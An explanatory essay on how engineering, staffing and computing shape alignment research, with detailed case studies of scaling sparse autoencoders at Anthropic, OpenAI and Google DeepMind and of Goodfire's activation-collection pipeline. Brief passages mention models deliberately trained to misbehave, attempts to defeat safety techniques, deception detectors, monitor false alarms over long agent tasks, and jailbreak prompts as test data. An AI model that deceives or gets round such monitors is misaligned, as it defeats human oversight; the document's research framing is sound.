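# Engineering and staffing constraints on alignment research

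## The people and the engineering behind alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some of it is theoretical work, in which people prove theorems or reason about systems that nobody has built yet, but most of it is empirical. Researchers devise safety techniques, which are meant to make a model's behaviour safer or detect when it is unsafe, and test them in experiments on existing models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from the company that makes the Claude models, lists several lines of such work. One is scalable oversight, which means keeping a model helpful and honest on tasks where it surpasses the people supervising it. Another is AI control, the search for ways to keep a model harmless in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The team also builds "model organisms", which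 are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study how misbehaviour arises.

Experiments like these need a great deal of software and computing power. They also need people to hire staff, pay bills and keep several projects moving at once. Alignment organisations report shortages of engineers, managers and operations staff. It is easier to establish that a given shortage exists than whether it slows the research.

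### Who does the work

*AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names three main employers: AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have safety teams, and there are academic groups at MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley. Some researchers work at small start-ups, and governments have set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that test models.

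These employers differ most in their access to models. A team inside a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general models) can retrain the company's own systems and look inside them, and its findings may go straight into a product. Outsiders mostly use either open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or a company's models through an interface that returns text and hides the internals. To train or inspect a large open model, they must find machines to run it on. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley founded in 2022, rents its own cluster of H100s, the Nvidia processors (GPUs) on which much of the field trains and runs models. It had a little over 30 staff when it published *Infrastructure Engineer*, an advertisement for someone to look after that cluster.

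Pay also differs. FAR.AI offered its infrastructure engineer $100,000 to $175,000 a year, while Anthropic offered its alignment research engineers $315,000 to $340,000 before equity. The jobs are not identical and the advertisements are undated, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the pay a nonprofit must compete with when it recruits engineers. 80,000 Hours guesses that university salaries are lower than either.

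Nobody has a good count of the people working on alignment research. The best recent estimate is in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column published in March. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to give the columnist, Parmy Olson, staffing figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. It found 373 people across the four companies, a little over 3% of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000. It estimated that 119 of them worked at Anthropic.

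OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low, and again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic argued that safety work runs through all its key teams, so a count of safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce AI risk. That is plausible, since a crawler cannot find an engineer whose public profile never mentions safety. But the method also overcounts. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties (payments to outsiders for reporting flaws), and it counted work on security and users' mental health as safety, along with alignment. The number of alignment researchers could therefore be well below 373 even if the number of safety staff is above it. 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked on technical ways of reducing existential risk from AI in 2022, but the two figures can't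 be compared to measure growth, because the 80,000 Hours figure covers the whole field and uses a much narrower definition. The Glass.ai count also does not separate engineers from researchers or managers, so it can't be used to work out which of them are scarce.

### From an idea to a published result

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, reveal when its answer is deceptive. A research lead proposes the project and decides what counts as success.

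An ML engineer, often called a "research engineer" in job advertisements, then builds the experiment. The engineer writes code that runs the model on a set of honest and deceptive answers, records the activations, trains a small detector on them and scores the detector on answers that were not used in training. A first version may handle 1,000 examples on a single GPU. If the result looks promising, the engineering work grows quickly. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, describes the next steps in a guide for software engineers: moving from 1,000 examples to millions and from one GPU to a cluster, cutting run times from days to hours, and finding out why part of an evaluation failed overnight. Somebody also has to repeat the test on other models and model sizes. At Anthropic, the same person may train a model to defeat the team's own safety technique, to see how easily the technique breaks,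 and later contribute figures and text to the paper.

Larger groups assign computing infrastructure to separate staff. FAR.AI wanted its infrastructure engineer to connect GPUs in different machines so that one training run could use them all, to track how much computing each experiment used, and to isolate sensitive data. The engineer was its first dedicated infrastructure hire, and FAR.AI planned to double its research team within twelve to eighteen months.

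Engineers can do all this well and still spend two months on the wrong experiment. A research manager keeps projects and the people on them on track, without necessarily setting the research direction. *About my job research manager*, written by someone who supports researchers in training, describes planning projects, setting weekly goals, commenting on which experiments to run and reviewing drafts. With some researchers, the job is only a short weekly check-in. In the detector project, the research manager might notice in the third week that the team is still refining its results on a small model and has not booked time on a large one. 80,000 Hours' *Research management* describes a broader job, in which the manager also ranks projects across an institute and raises money for them.

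Research operations is the work that keeps research running, including contracts, computing accounts, recruitment, budgets and offices. When FAR.AI advertised for its first operations employee in *Operations Manager* (2022), its executives and other staff had been sharing these tasks, from screening CVs to sending invoices and buying laptops. *Operations Lead*, from METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, adds payroll, working with outside lawyers and preparing board meetings. Palisade Research's *Technical Operations Specialist* adds administering grants and collaborations with outside researchers. None of this work appears in a published paper, but the detector project stalls if the cloud account runs out of credit or the new engineer has no visa. Without an operations worker, a researcher or an executive has to fix the problem.

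A program manager plans and coordinates work across several people or teams. Anthropic's *Technical Program Management, Alignment* describes someone who runs three or four projects at a time. They agree with researchers on what an evaluation of a model should achieve, find people in other teams to work on it, and deliver the result by a deadline. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Research* describes a more technical post, which includes helping to divide computing power between research and production and getting evaluations ready before a model launch. Anthropic wanted candidates with a background in ML research or engineering and offered $365,000 to $435,000, more than it offered the alignment research engineers. At smaller organisations, the same title often means something different. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* uses "programme manager" for a person who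 designs and runs events, workshops or fellowships (paid training placements, usually under a mentor).

The duties attached to these titles overlap a good deal. Anthropic's program manager for alignment handles contracts with outside collaborators, a job that falls to the operations lead at METR. BlueDot warns that research engineers at different organisations do very different mixtures of engineering and ML. Two organisations that say they cannot find research managers may therefore be looking for different people.

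### What it means for a technique to scale

To show that a technique scales, researchers have to demonstrate that it still works under more demanding conditions than those of the first experiment, without requiring too many resources. 80,000 Hours sets a similar standard for any practical solution, which has to keep working as AI systems improve and leave them useful enough to compete with less safe ones. Conditions can become more demanding in four ways, and a technique may handle one but fail on another.

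People usually use "scale" to mean model size. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) observed in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that ML systems were acquiring new capabilities as they grew, and that large models had brought new safety problems. This is the main reason a result on a small model may not carry over. If a small model cannot keep up a consistent deception over a long conversation, a detector tested on that model has been tested only on clumsy deception, and we learn little from its score about how well it would detect skilled deception. Supervision methods may also fail to carry over, because people who can check and correct a weak model's answers may be unable to check a strong model's. Larger models also represent more concepts internally, so the tools for reading them may have to grow as well. These tools include the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to re-express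 a model's activations as a few active "features" out of many.

Techniques do not always get worse with model size. A larger model may follow a safety instruction more reliably because it understands the instruction better. Someone has to run the large experiment to find out whether a given technique gets better or worse.

Experiments on large models require different engineering from experiments on small ones. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill ten H100s, and the engineer has to split the model across them and synchronise their work. Training a model needs much more memory than running it. Full fine-tuning with a common optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so even the 7-billion-parameter model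 needs about 112 gigabytes and no longer fits on one H100.

Larger datasets also require more engineering. If one GPU takes a second per example, 1,000 examples take 17 minutes and a million take eleven and a half days. A fault that spoils one example in 10,000 will probably never show up in the small run, but will spoil about a hundred examples in the large one. For the large run, the engineer needs code that spreads the work over many GPUs, notices failures and retries them without restarting the whole run.

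In deployment, users are waiting for an answer. A safety classifier (a model that labels requests or replies as harmful or harmless) might add a tenth to the computation needed for each reply. Nobody would notice this in an experiment, but a company that ran the classifier on every conversation would need roughly a tenth more hardware to serve the same customers. Anthropic employs a program manager for this stage, who makes sure that classifiers work across all its platforms at a launch, within limits on capacity and on how much they disrupt users.

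Longer tasks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on one harmless step in a thousand, a rate that would look excellent on single replies. If an AI agent takes a thousand steps to finish a job, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Binding constraints

An organisation may report several shortages at once but be held back by only one. The binding constraint is the only input whose increase would raise output.

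A hypothetical team has ideas for eight experiments a month, engineers to build three, and computing power to run ten. Every experiment needs an idea, engineering and computing power, so the team completes only three a month. Another researcher with two more ideas a month wouldn't raise that number, and neither would more GPUs. An engineer who can build one more experiment a month would raise it to four, and further engineers would keep raising it until the team completed eight. Researchers would then become the binding constraint, because the team would have run out of ideas.

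In a real team, these inputs can partly replace one another. Researchers can write code, if slowly, and engineers can get more out of the available computing power. BlueDot's guide mentions raising GPU utilization from 30% to 90%, which triples the work the same hardware does, so a team that thinks it needs more GPUs may instead need an engineer. Vacancies are also a poor guide to which input a team needs most. A post that stays empty for a year shows that suitable people are hard to find, but not how much more research the team would finish if it filled the post. In the invented team, the researcher post might be the hardest to fill even though filling it would help the least.

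### The claim that engineers are the constraint

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours published *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, which Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, wrote with the organisation's staff. Olsson reported that some AI safety research teams wanted to hire a growing number of software and ML research engineers because coding experiments could answer some of their questions.

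The stronger claim, that a lack of engineers was what limited the work, goes back to a 2021 post by Andy Jones of Anthropic. His argument started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before and that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. Jones did not think GPT-3 was dangerous in itself, but he thought that it might already have some of the problems of future, more powerful systems, and that solving them there might help to solve them later. Safety researchers, who had mostly made predictions until then, could now run experiments. But the experiments needed hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of custom software, and few people in the field had learned to build software like that. Jones wrote that Anthropic would have liked more researchers and operations staff too, but that the shortage of engineers was what limited its safety work. Several other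 organisations had told him the same.

Jones said that anyone who could write a "substantial pull request" for a major ML library within a few weeks should apply at once. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, such as a new feature or a fix for a serious bug. 80,000 Hours still repeats this test in its guide, next to a similar one from Google DeepMind, whose safety team wanted to hear from people who could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. Neither test requires much knowledge of alignment. Jones had two firm requirements, that people be great software engineers and easy to get on with. He welcomed people who were comfortable with ML papers or had thought a lot about AI safety, but several of Anthropic's engineers had few or none of the extras he listed.

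The post describes conditions in 2021, when Anthropic was a young company and experiments on large language models were new to the field. Its author was recruiting for Anthropic at the time. He relied on what he saw there and what colleagues elsewhere had told him, which is a fair basis for saying that engineers were hard to hire, but he gave no figures for how many experiments had waited for an engineer.

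## Anthropic's scaling of sparse autoencoders

In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team published a method that uses sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations down into concepts people can recognise. The team had tried it on a one-layer toy language model. By May 2024, it had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Scaling the method up took considerable work on data storage, job scheduling and GPU code. The team described some of that work publicly, so we can examine more closely Jones's claim that a shortage of engineers limited safety research.

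### How a sparse autoencoder works

The activations of one layer of a model are a list of numbers, one per neuron. They are hard to interpret because most neurons don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The concepts interfere little with each other as long as only a few are present at once.

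A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those combinations. Its first layer, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature activations f₁, f₂, …, fₙ. Each one is a weighted sum of the original numbers plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The second layer, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the original activations by adding the directions up:

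x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant offset. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over billions of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and nobody could make sense of the result. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

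This loss has a loophole. If the autoencoder halves a feature's activation and doubles the length of its direction, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty on that feature halves. In 2023 the team closed the loophole by forcing every direction to have length 1. In 2024 it dropped that rule and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, so that the second term became λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖). Halving the activation and doubling the length now leaves the penalty unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lists this change among the bigger improvements of the project.

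### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons in a toy model. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. For a large model with a layer of 10,000 neurons, they estimated that an autoencoder with a hundred features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model itself. They expected much of their research agenda to depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem".

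For Claude 3 Sonnet, the team trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. It used activations taken halfway through the model from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream is narrower than the layers of neurons, so training took less compute. Anthropic does not disclose the stream's width. If it were 10,000 numbers wide, the largest autoencoder would have about 670 billion parameters, which at two bytes per parameter would fill the memory of 17 H100s. Adly Templeton wrote the code that split the autoencoder across several processors.

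At that size, finding good settings by trial and error was impractical. The team instead trained many small autoencoders and fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict how the loss changes with the amount of computation. The computation a run needs is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. As computation increased, the loss fell as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to set the length of the largest run and its learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

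On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, others to errors in code, deception or biological weapons. To test whether a feature influenced the model, Templeton and colleagues fixed its activation at an unusually high value and examined what the model wrote. When they set a feature for unsafe code to five times its observed maximum, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of a deception feature, since a model can have one without being deceptive.

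The largest autoencoder was also wasteful. About 65% of its 34 million features were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live features. The share of dead features was 35% for the middle autoencoder and 2% for the smallest.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

To train an autoencoder, engineers first run the model on a large body of text and store its activations. In their original order, neighbouring vectors come from the same document. One batch might come entirely from a recipe and the next from a contract, and the autoencoder could learn patterns that exist only because of the order. For the 2023 paper, the team took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them, so that each batch of 8,192 vectors drew on many texts.

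Shuffling the data was trivial while it fit on one GPU. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how the engineers shuffled it once it no longer fit. They chose a method they could write quickly. They generated a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among K jobs. Each job read all the data from beginning to end, picked out the 1/K that belonged in its part of the output, and saved it.

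Each shuffle job has to read the whole dataset, however many jobs there are. A shuffle took hours at first and later took days. By the time of the 2023 paper, the team had 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. (The paper mentions only 10 billion vectors, and the engineering post doesn't explain the difference.) At one gigabyte per second, a job needs 28 hours to read 100 terabytes. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes of output in memory, the team needs 1,000 jobs, which together read 100 petabytes to shuffle 100 terabytes.

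The replacement extended a method from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. In one pass, N jobs each read a different 1/N of the data, shuffle it in memory and split it into K files. The first files from all the jobs together hold the data for the first 1/K of the final order, the second files hold the data for the next 1/K, and so on. Each group still needs shuffling but is 1/K the size of the original dataset. If a group fits in one machine's memory, that machine can do the final shuffle. Otherwise, the engineers run another pass on it.

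In Anthropic's example, each job has 100 gigabytes of memory and writes a hundred files of one gigabyte, so every pass makes the remaining shuffles a hundred times smaller. One pass can handle 100 gigabytes, two can handle 10 terabytes, three a petabyte and four 100 petabytes. The team's 100 terabytes therefore needs three passes:

1. A thousand jobs each read 100 gigabytes and write a hundred files. Each group contains a thousand files, or one terabyte.
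2. Ten jobs share each one-terabyte group and again write a hundred files apiece. Each new group contains ten files, or 10 gigabytes.
3. A group of 10 gigabytes fits in memory, so a single job shuffles it and writes the result.

The jobs read every data point three times, for a total of 300 terabytes instead of 100 petabytes. Anthropic did not claim that any of this was novel, and said that better and faster implementations surely existed. But after the change, the team no longer had to think about shuffling.

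### Finding examples for millions of features

A trained autoencoder produces millions of numbered but unlabeled features. Someone could discover that feature 31,164,353 of the largest autoencoder represents the Golden Gate Bridge only by looking at text that activated it. Text that activates a feature weakly is also useful, because the feature may respond to more than its strongest examples suggest. For example, the bridge feature also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

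The team collected examples for every feature from a set of 100 million tokens. With 34 million features, that makes 3.4 quadrillion token-feature pairs. Sparsity greatly reduces the number that matter, because fewer than 300 features are active per token, which leaves at most about 30 billion activations above zero. A single job did all this work at first, but the project soon outgrew it.

In the newer pipeline, each job takes one slice of the tokens and one slice of the features. The model's activations are already stored, so nobody has to run the model again. For each of its features, the job keeps a fixed number of the most strongly activating tokens, and ten times as many chosen at random from all the tokens in its slice that activate the feature. A second set of jobs, split by feature only, merges these lists. Suppose there are 100 slices of tokens and the team wants the 20 strongest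 examples of each feature. The second job only has to compare 100 lists of 20 for each feature, because any token in the overall top 20 must also be in the top 20 of its own slice.

Researchers also need to see how a feature responds to the words around each example. In the first version of this step, each job took a group of features and loaded the activations for their examples. Those examples were scattered randomly across the dataset, and the job couldn't easily read only the parts it needed. To fix this, the engineers added a pass in which each job reads one slice of the activations and copies what each group of features will need into a separate file. A final pass, split by feature, opens those files, computes the activations on the surrounding words, and saves the results for a website where researchers browse the features.

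As with the new shuffle, the engineers got rid of wasteful reading by adding a pass that sorts the data into files for the next stage. This is ordinary data engineering that someone with no knowledge of alignment could have done, which fits Jones's test for applicants.

### OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4

OpenAI reached a similar scale at almost the same time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2024) describes training an autoencoder with 16 million features (called "latents" in the paper) on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

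They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK. After the encoder has computed all the feature activations, the autoencoder keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. Researchers can choose the number of active features directly, without searching for the λ that produces it. TopK also avoids shrinkage, in which the penalty pushes all activations towards zero and makes the autoencoder underestimate the ones that matter.

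Dead features were as much of a problem for OpenAI as for Anthropic. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of OpenAI's experiments. The team solved most of this by starting each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions and adding a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The second loss increased computation by about 10%. In the 16-million-feature autoencoder, only 7% of features were dead, leaving roughly 15 million live ones. That is more than Anthropic got from an autoencoder twice the size, though the two companies were studying different models.

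OpenAI's systems work was harder than the shuffle. Engineers usually split a large language model across GPUs by its layers, but an autoencoder has only two, so OpenAI cut each layer into 512 parts. TopK required these parts to exchange their largest activations to find the k largest overall. To keep this communication from taking up most of the training time, the team limited how many candidates each part could send and trained on batches of 131,072 tokens, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier projects. It also wrote GPU code that skipped the zeros, which in theory cuts the computation by up to a factor of six. Gao and colleagues estimate that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest sizes, and say that their largest runs would not have been feasible without this work.

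They also measured what greater size buys. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens that an autoencoder needed before it stopped improving grew as about the 0.65th power of the number of features. Ten times as many features therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens, and around 45 times as much computation. For autoencoders trained to that point with n features, k of them active, the team fitted this formula for the reconstruction error:

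L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The error is measured as a fraction of the variance, so 0 would be a perfect reconstruction. With 32 active features, the second term is about 0.20 however many features the autoencoder has. The first term falls from 0.16 at 1 million features to 0.10 at 16 million, so the total error falls from about 0.36 to 0.30. Adding features reduces the error by less and less, and with k fixed at 32 never brings it below about 0.20. The fit also underestimates the error of the largest autoencoder, which OpenAI lacked the computing power to train until it stopped improving. Larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

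To test the autoencoder, the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and ran the rest of the model. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A researcher who studies only the autoencoder's features therefore misses much of the information GPT-4 uses.

### Was engineering the constraint?

Anthropic published its post on the engineering in June 2024 as a recruitment notice. The interpretability team had 18 members and wanted at least five senior engineers and two managers. In the post, Anthropic predicts that engineering will be one of the major bottlenecks in interpretability. Like Jones's post, it gives no count of the experiments that had to wait for an engineer. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published three weeks earlier, includes a hiring note for managers and research scientists as well as engineers.

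The project's history suggests that the constraint changed. Before 2023, the team did not know which method would work. It spent significant time trying to build models without superposition, until Brian Chen produced models whose neurons mostly activated one at a time but still responded to unrelated things. It also tried several classic algorithms before settling on sparse autoencoders. With more engineers, the team might have run these experiments sooner, but none of the experiments required handling 100 terabytes of data.

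Even once the autoencoders looked promising, the team held back from investing heavily in infrastructure. Anthropic explains that many research ideas fail, so the team waits until an idea has had some success before making that investment. The slow shuffle resulted from this policy. Engineers could have built a scalable version from the start but chose one that was quicker to write. That was probably the right decision, since the work would have been wasted if the autoencoders had failed, but it means the team had accepted some of the later delay in advance.

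The case for an engineering constraint is much stronger for the months between the two papers. The team had a method that worked on a small model, a clear reason to try it on a large one, and shuffles that took days. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists many infrastructure contributions, including a system for running interdependent jobs on the cluster and a standard set of baseline runs that caught accidental regressions. Jones extended the code that records and alters the model's activations. But most of these people moved back and forth between engineering and research, so nobody can say exactly how much engineering the result took.

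In the 2024 paper, Templeton and colleagues described other limits. They thought that they might be orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, and that finding them in every layer would take much more computation than training Sonnet had, so researchers need better algorithms. They also had no reliable way to tell a good set of features from a bad one, and faster data processing would not have helped with that. The loss is only a proxy for what researchers want, which is features that people can understand and that explain the model's behaviour. When the team tried a different sparsity penalty, its usual measures improved but the features became harder to interpret, for reasons it could not identify.

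### Google DeepMind's practical test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also made scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models one of its two main goals in 2024. In 2025, the team tested whether the autoencoders were useful for a practical task, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the disappointing results.

The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team thought a probe that used only a few autoencoder features might do better on unfamiliar prompts. If the features matched the model's own concepts, such a probe would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

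The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training), and the test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The model was Gemma 2 9B, an open model for which DeepMind had already released autoencoders.

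Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These did worse too, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the task required.

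The autoencoders did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in how often they ended with a bracket, and the team cleaned up the data. The cleanup may have hurt the autoencoders in the comparison, since linear probes might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets.

Smith and colleagues would not have changed course because of this experiment alone, but other groups had reported similar disappointments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looked for advantages in several uses of probes and found that simple methods could match the apparent gains. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they described being misled by promising results that disappeared when they compared the autoencoders with a strong enough alternative. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran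 Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two findings are not fully independent. DeepMind's team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as a tool, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

Some readers thought the test was unfair. One commenter pointed out that Smith and colleagues began with a human-defined concept and a set of labelled examples, which is what linear probes are made for. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, and its representation of harmful intent may differ slightly from our concept while being closer to the one the model uses. The commenter suggested testing whether the features could predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse.

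Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used sparse autoencoders himself, also doubted that probing was a good test of whether they represent concepts crisply. He expected them to matter most where nobody can collect the labelled data that a probe needs. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies too heavily on gender. A researcher can find and remove the autoencoder features related to gender without any text labelled by gender. He admitted that deleting certain words from the text also works well on this task, so it was an easier test than he had thought.

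The disagreement was partly about what people had hoped for. Marks wrote that many had seen sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what happens inside a model. He agreed that they now had good reason to be disappointed. But he had always treated the method as a sophisticated way of grouping activations, and thought that even a rough understanding of a model could be useful.

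I think DeepMind's experiment is strong evidence against using these autoencoders for a job that people can define and label in advance. It is much weaker evidence about discovering problems that nobody has thought to look for, which it did not try to measure. The autoencoders helped in the one part of the project that resembled discovery, the search for flaws in the dataset, although the team thought it could plausibly have found the same flaws without them.

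### The method in 2026

Sparse autoencoders remain useful for exploring a model and forming hypotheses, which researchers can then check by other means. Researchers are still testing whether the features that are easiest to interpret are also the best ones for steering a model's behaviour. When Anthropic's team reissued *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues added an abstract in which they acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

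The engineering made it possible to study these questions in a production model. In 2023, nobody knew whether the method would work on models much larger than toy models. It does work, in the sense that it finds recognisable concepts that influence what the model writes. Groups outside the frontier companies now collect activations from models with a trillion parameters. Even if engineers made them ten times larger, someone would still need to find a safety task on which the autoencoders outperform a linear probe.

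## Reading a trillion-parameter model from outside the company that built it

Kimi K2 Thinking is a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI designed to reason step by step while using software tools such as search, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025). Anyone can download its weights, so outsiders can study its activations much as Anthropic's staff studied those of Claude 3 Sonnet, if they can run the model fast enough.

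The interpretability company Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens overnight from a trillion-parameter model that another company had built. Michael Anderson, Michael Byun and Tucker Fross explain how in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which Goodfire published in February 2026. Few research groups have engineers who could do the same. Most rely on shared tools, which save them much of the work but limit the experiments they can run.

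### Why Goodfire needed an inference server

Goodfire wanted the activations to train a sparse autoencoder. It says that training a useful autoencoder takes tens of millions of tokens for a smaller model but billions for a model of this size. Three billion tokens is about half of English Wikipedia.

The simple way to collect activations is to attach a hook to the model, a function that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen layer, and save the numbers there. Goodfire takes 100 tokens per second as a typical speed for a naive setup. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take 30 million seconds, or 347 days. (The post says "over a year".)

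Companies that serve a model to many users run it on an inference server, a program that keeps the GPUs as busy as possible. SGLang and vLLM are leading open-source examples. Goodfire modified SGLang, which it thought would need fewer changes than vLLM, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs while saving activations. Ten such machines process 140,000 tokens per second, or about 3 billion in six hours.

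Part of this speed comes from giving the model text that was already written. A language model reads its prompt in a phase called prefill, processing many tokens in parallel. It then writes its reply in a phase called decode, one token at a time, which is much slower per token. Goodfire generated the replies it wanted to study in advance and fed them back in as input, so it could collect all the activations during prefill. This works because a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. The six hours don't include any time spent generating replies.

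### How the optimisations get in the way

An inference server is fast because it rearranges the work, which makes it harder to save activations and match them to the text they came from.

With continuous batching, the server joins whatever tokens are ready into one long row instead of waiting for a batch of texts of equal length. The row might hold the end of a contract, a whole recipe and the start of a computer program. The activations come out in the same row, with nothing to mark where one text stops and the next begins.

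Chunked prefill splits long prompts into pieces and processes them in separate passes, which limits peak memory use. The activations for a single document may therefore arrive in several batches.

Moonshot's trillion-parameter model is too big for one GPU. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up two terabytes. Moonshot released most of the weights at four bits each, so eight GPUs can hold them. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU stores a slice of a layer's weights and computes part of the result, and the GPUs then add their parts together. If an engineer saves the activations before this addition, each GPU's copy is incomplete. Saving them on every GPU afterwards produces eight identical copies.

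Finally, inference servers use CUDA graphs, which are recordings of a sequence of GPU operations. Replaying a recording is faster than launching each operation separately, but its steps are fixed in advance, which makes it hard to add code that decides during the run whether to save something.

### From the GPU to the disk

Goodfire worked around two of these problems. It captured the residual stream at the end of a layer, when the GPUs had synchronised and held the complete activations, so it didn't need code to assemble them. It also did without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode.

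The engineers still had to get the data off the GPU without making the model wait. Copying to the computer's main memory is slow, and writing to disk runs at yet another speed. Goodfire separated these operations so that each could run at its own pace:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, a part of its own memory set aside in advance. This is quick because the data never leaves the GPU, and the model can carry on with the next batch.
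2. The server adds a small record to a queue in main memory. The record contains the location of the copy, information about the tokens it came from, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A side thread, running alongside the model, picks up the record, waits for the signal and moves the activations to main memory.
4. A second thread separates the batch into documents, labels and compresses the activations, and writes them to disk.

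The last step undoes the server's rearrangement. Suppose the server processes 4,000 tokens per pass, and its first pass contains a recipe of 1,000 tokens followed by the first 3,000 tokens of a contract. The writer thread cuts the activations after row 1,000 and numbers the contract's rows from zero. When the next 4,000 tokens of the contract arrive in the second pass, the thread has to number their rows from 3,000 so that a later program can join the two pieces.

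A mistake in this bookkeeping could easily go unnoticed, because an autoencoder would learn the same features even if every label were wrong. Researchers would then interpret those features from the wrong text.

The finished dataset is about 33 terabytes compressed, or 11 kilobytes per token, compared with one kilobyte per data point for Anthropic's one-layer model. At 14,000 tokens per second, each machine must write about 154 megabytes of compressed data per second, which an ordinary solid-state drive can manage. The hard part was keeping the transfers and labels in order while the model ran at full speed.

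### What the engineering saved

Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, which makes the new pipeline about 28 times faster. This is a better comparison than the 347 days, which assumes a much slower setup without ten machines working in parallel.

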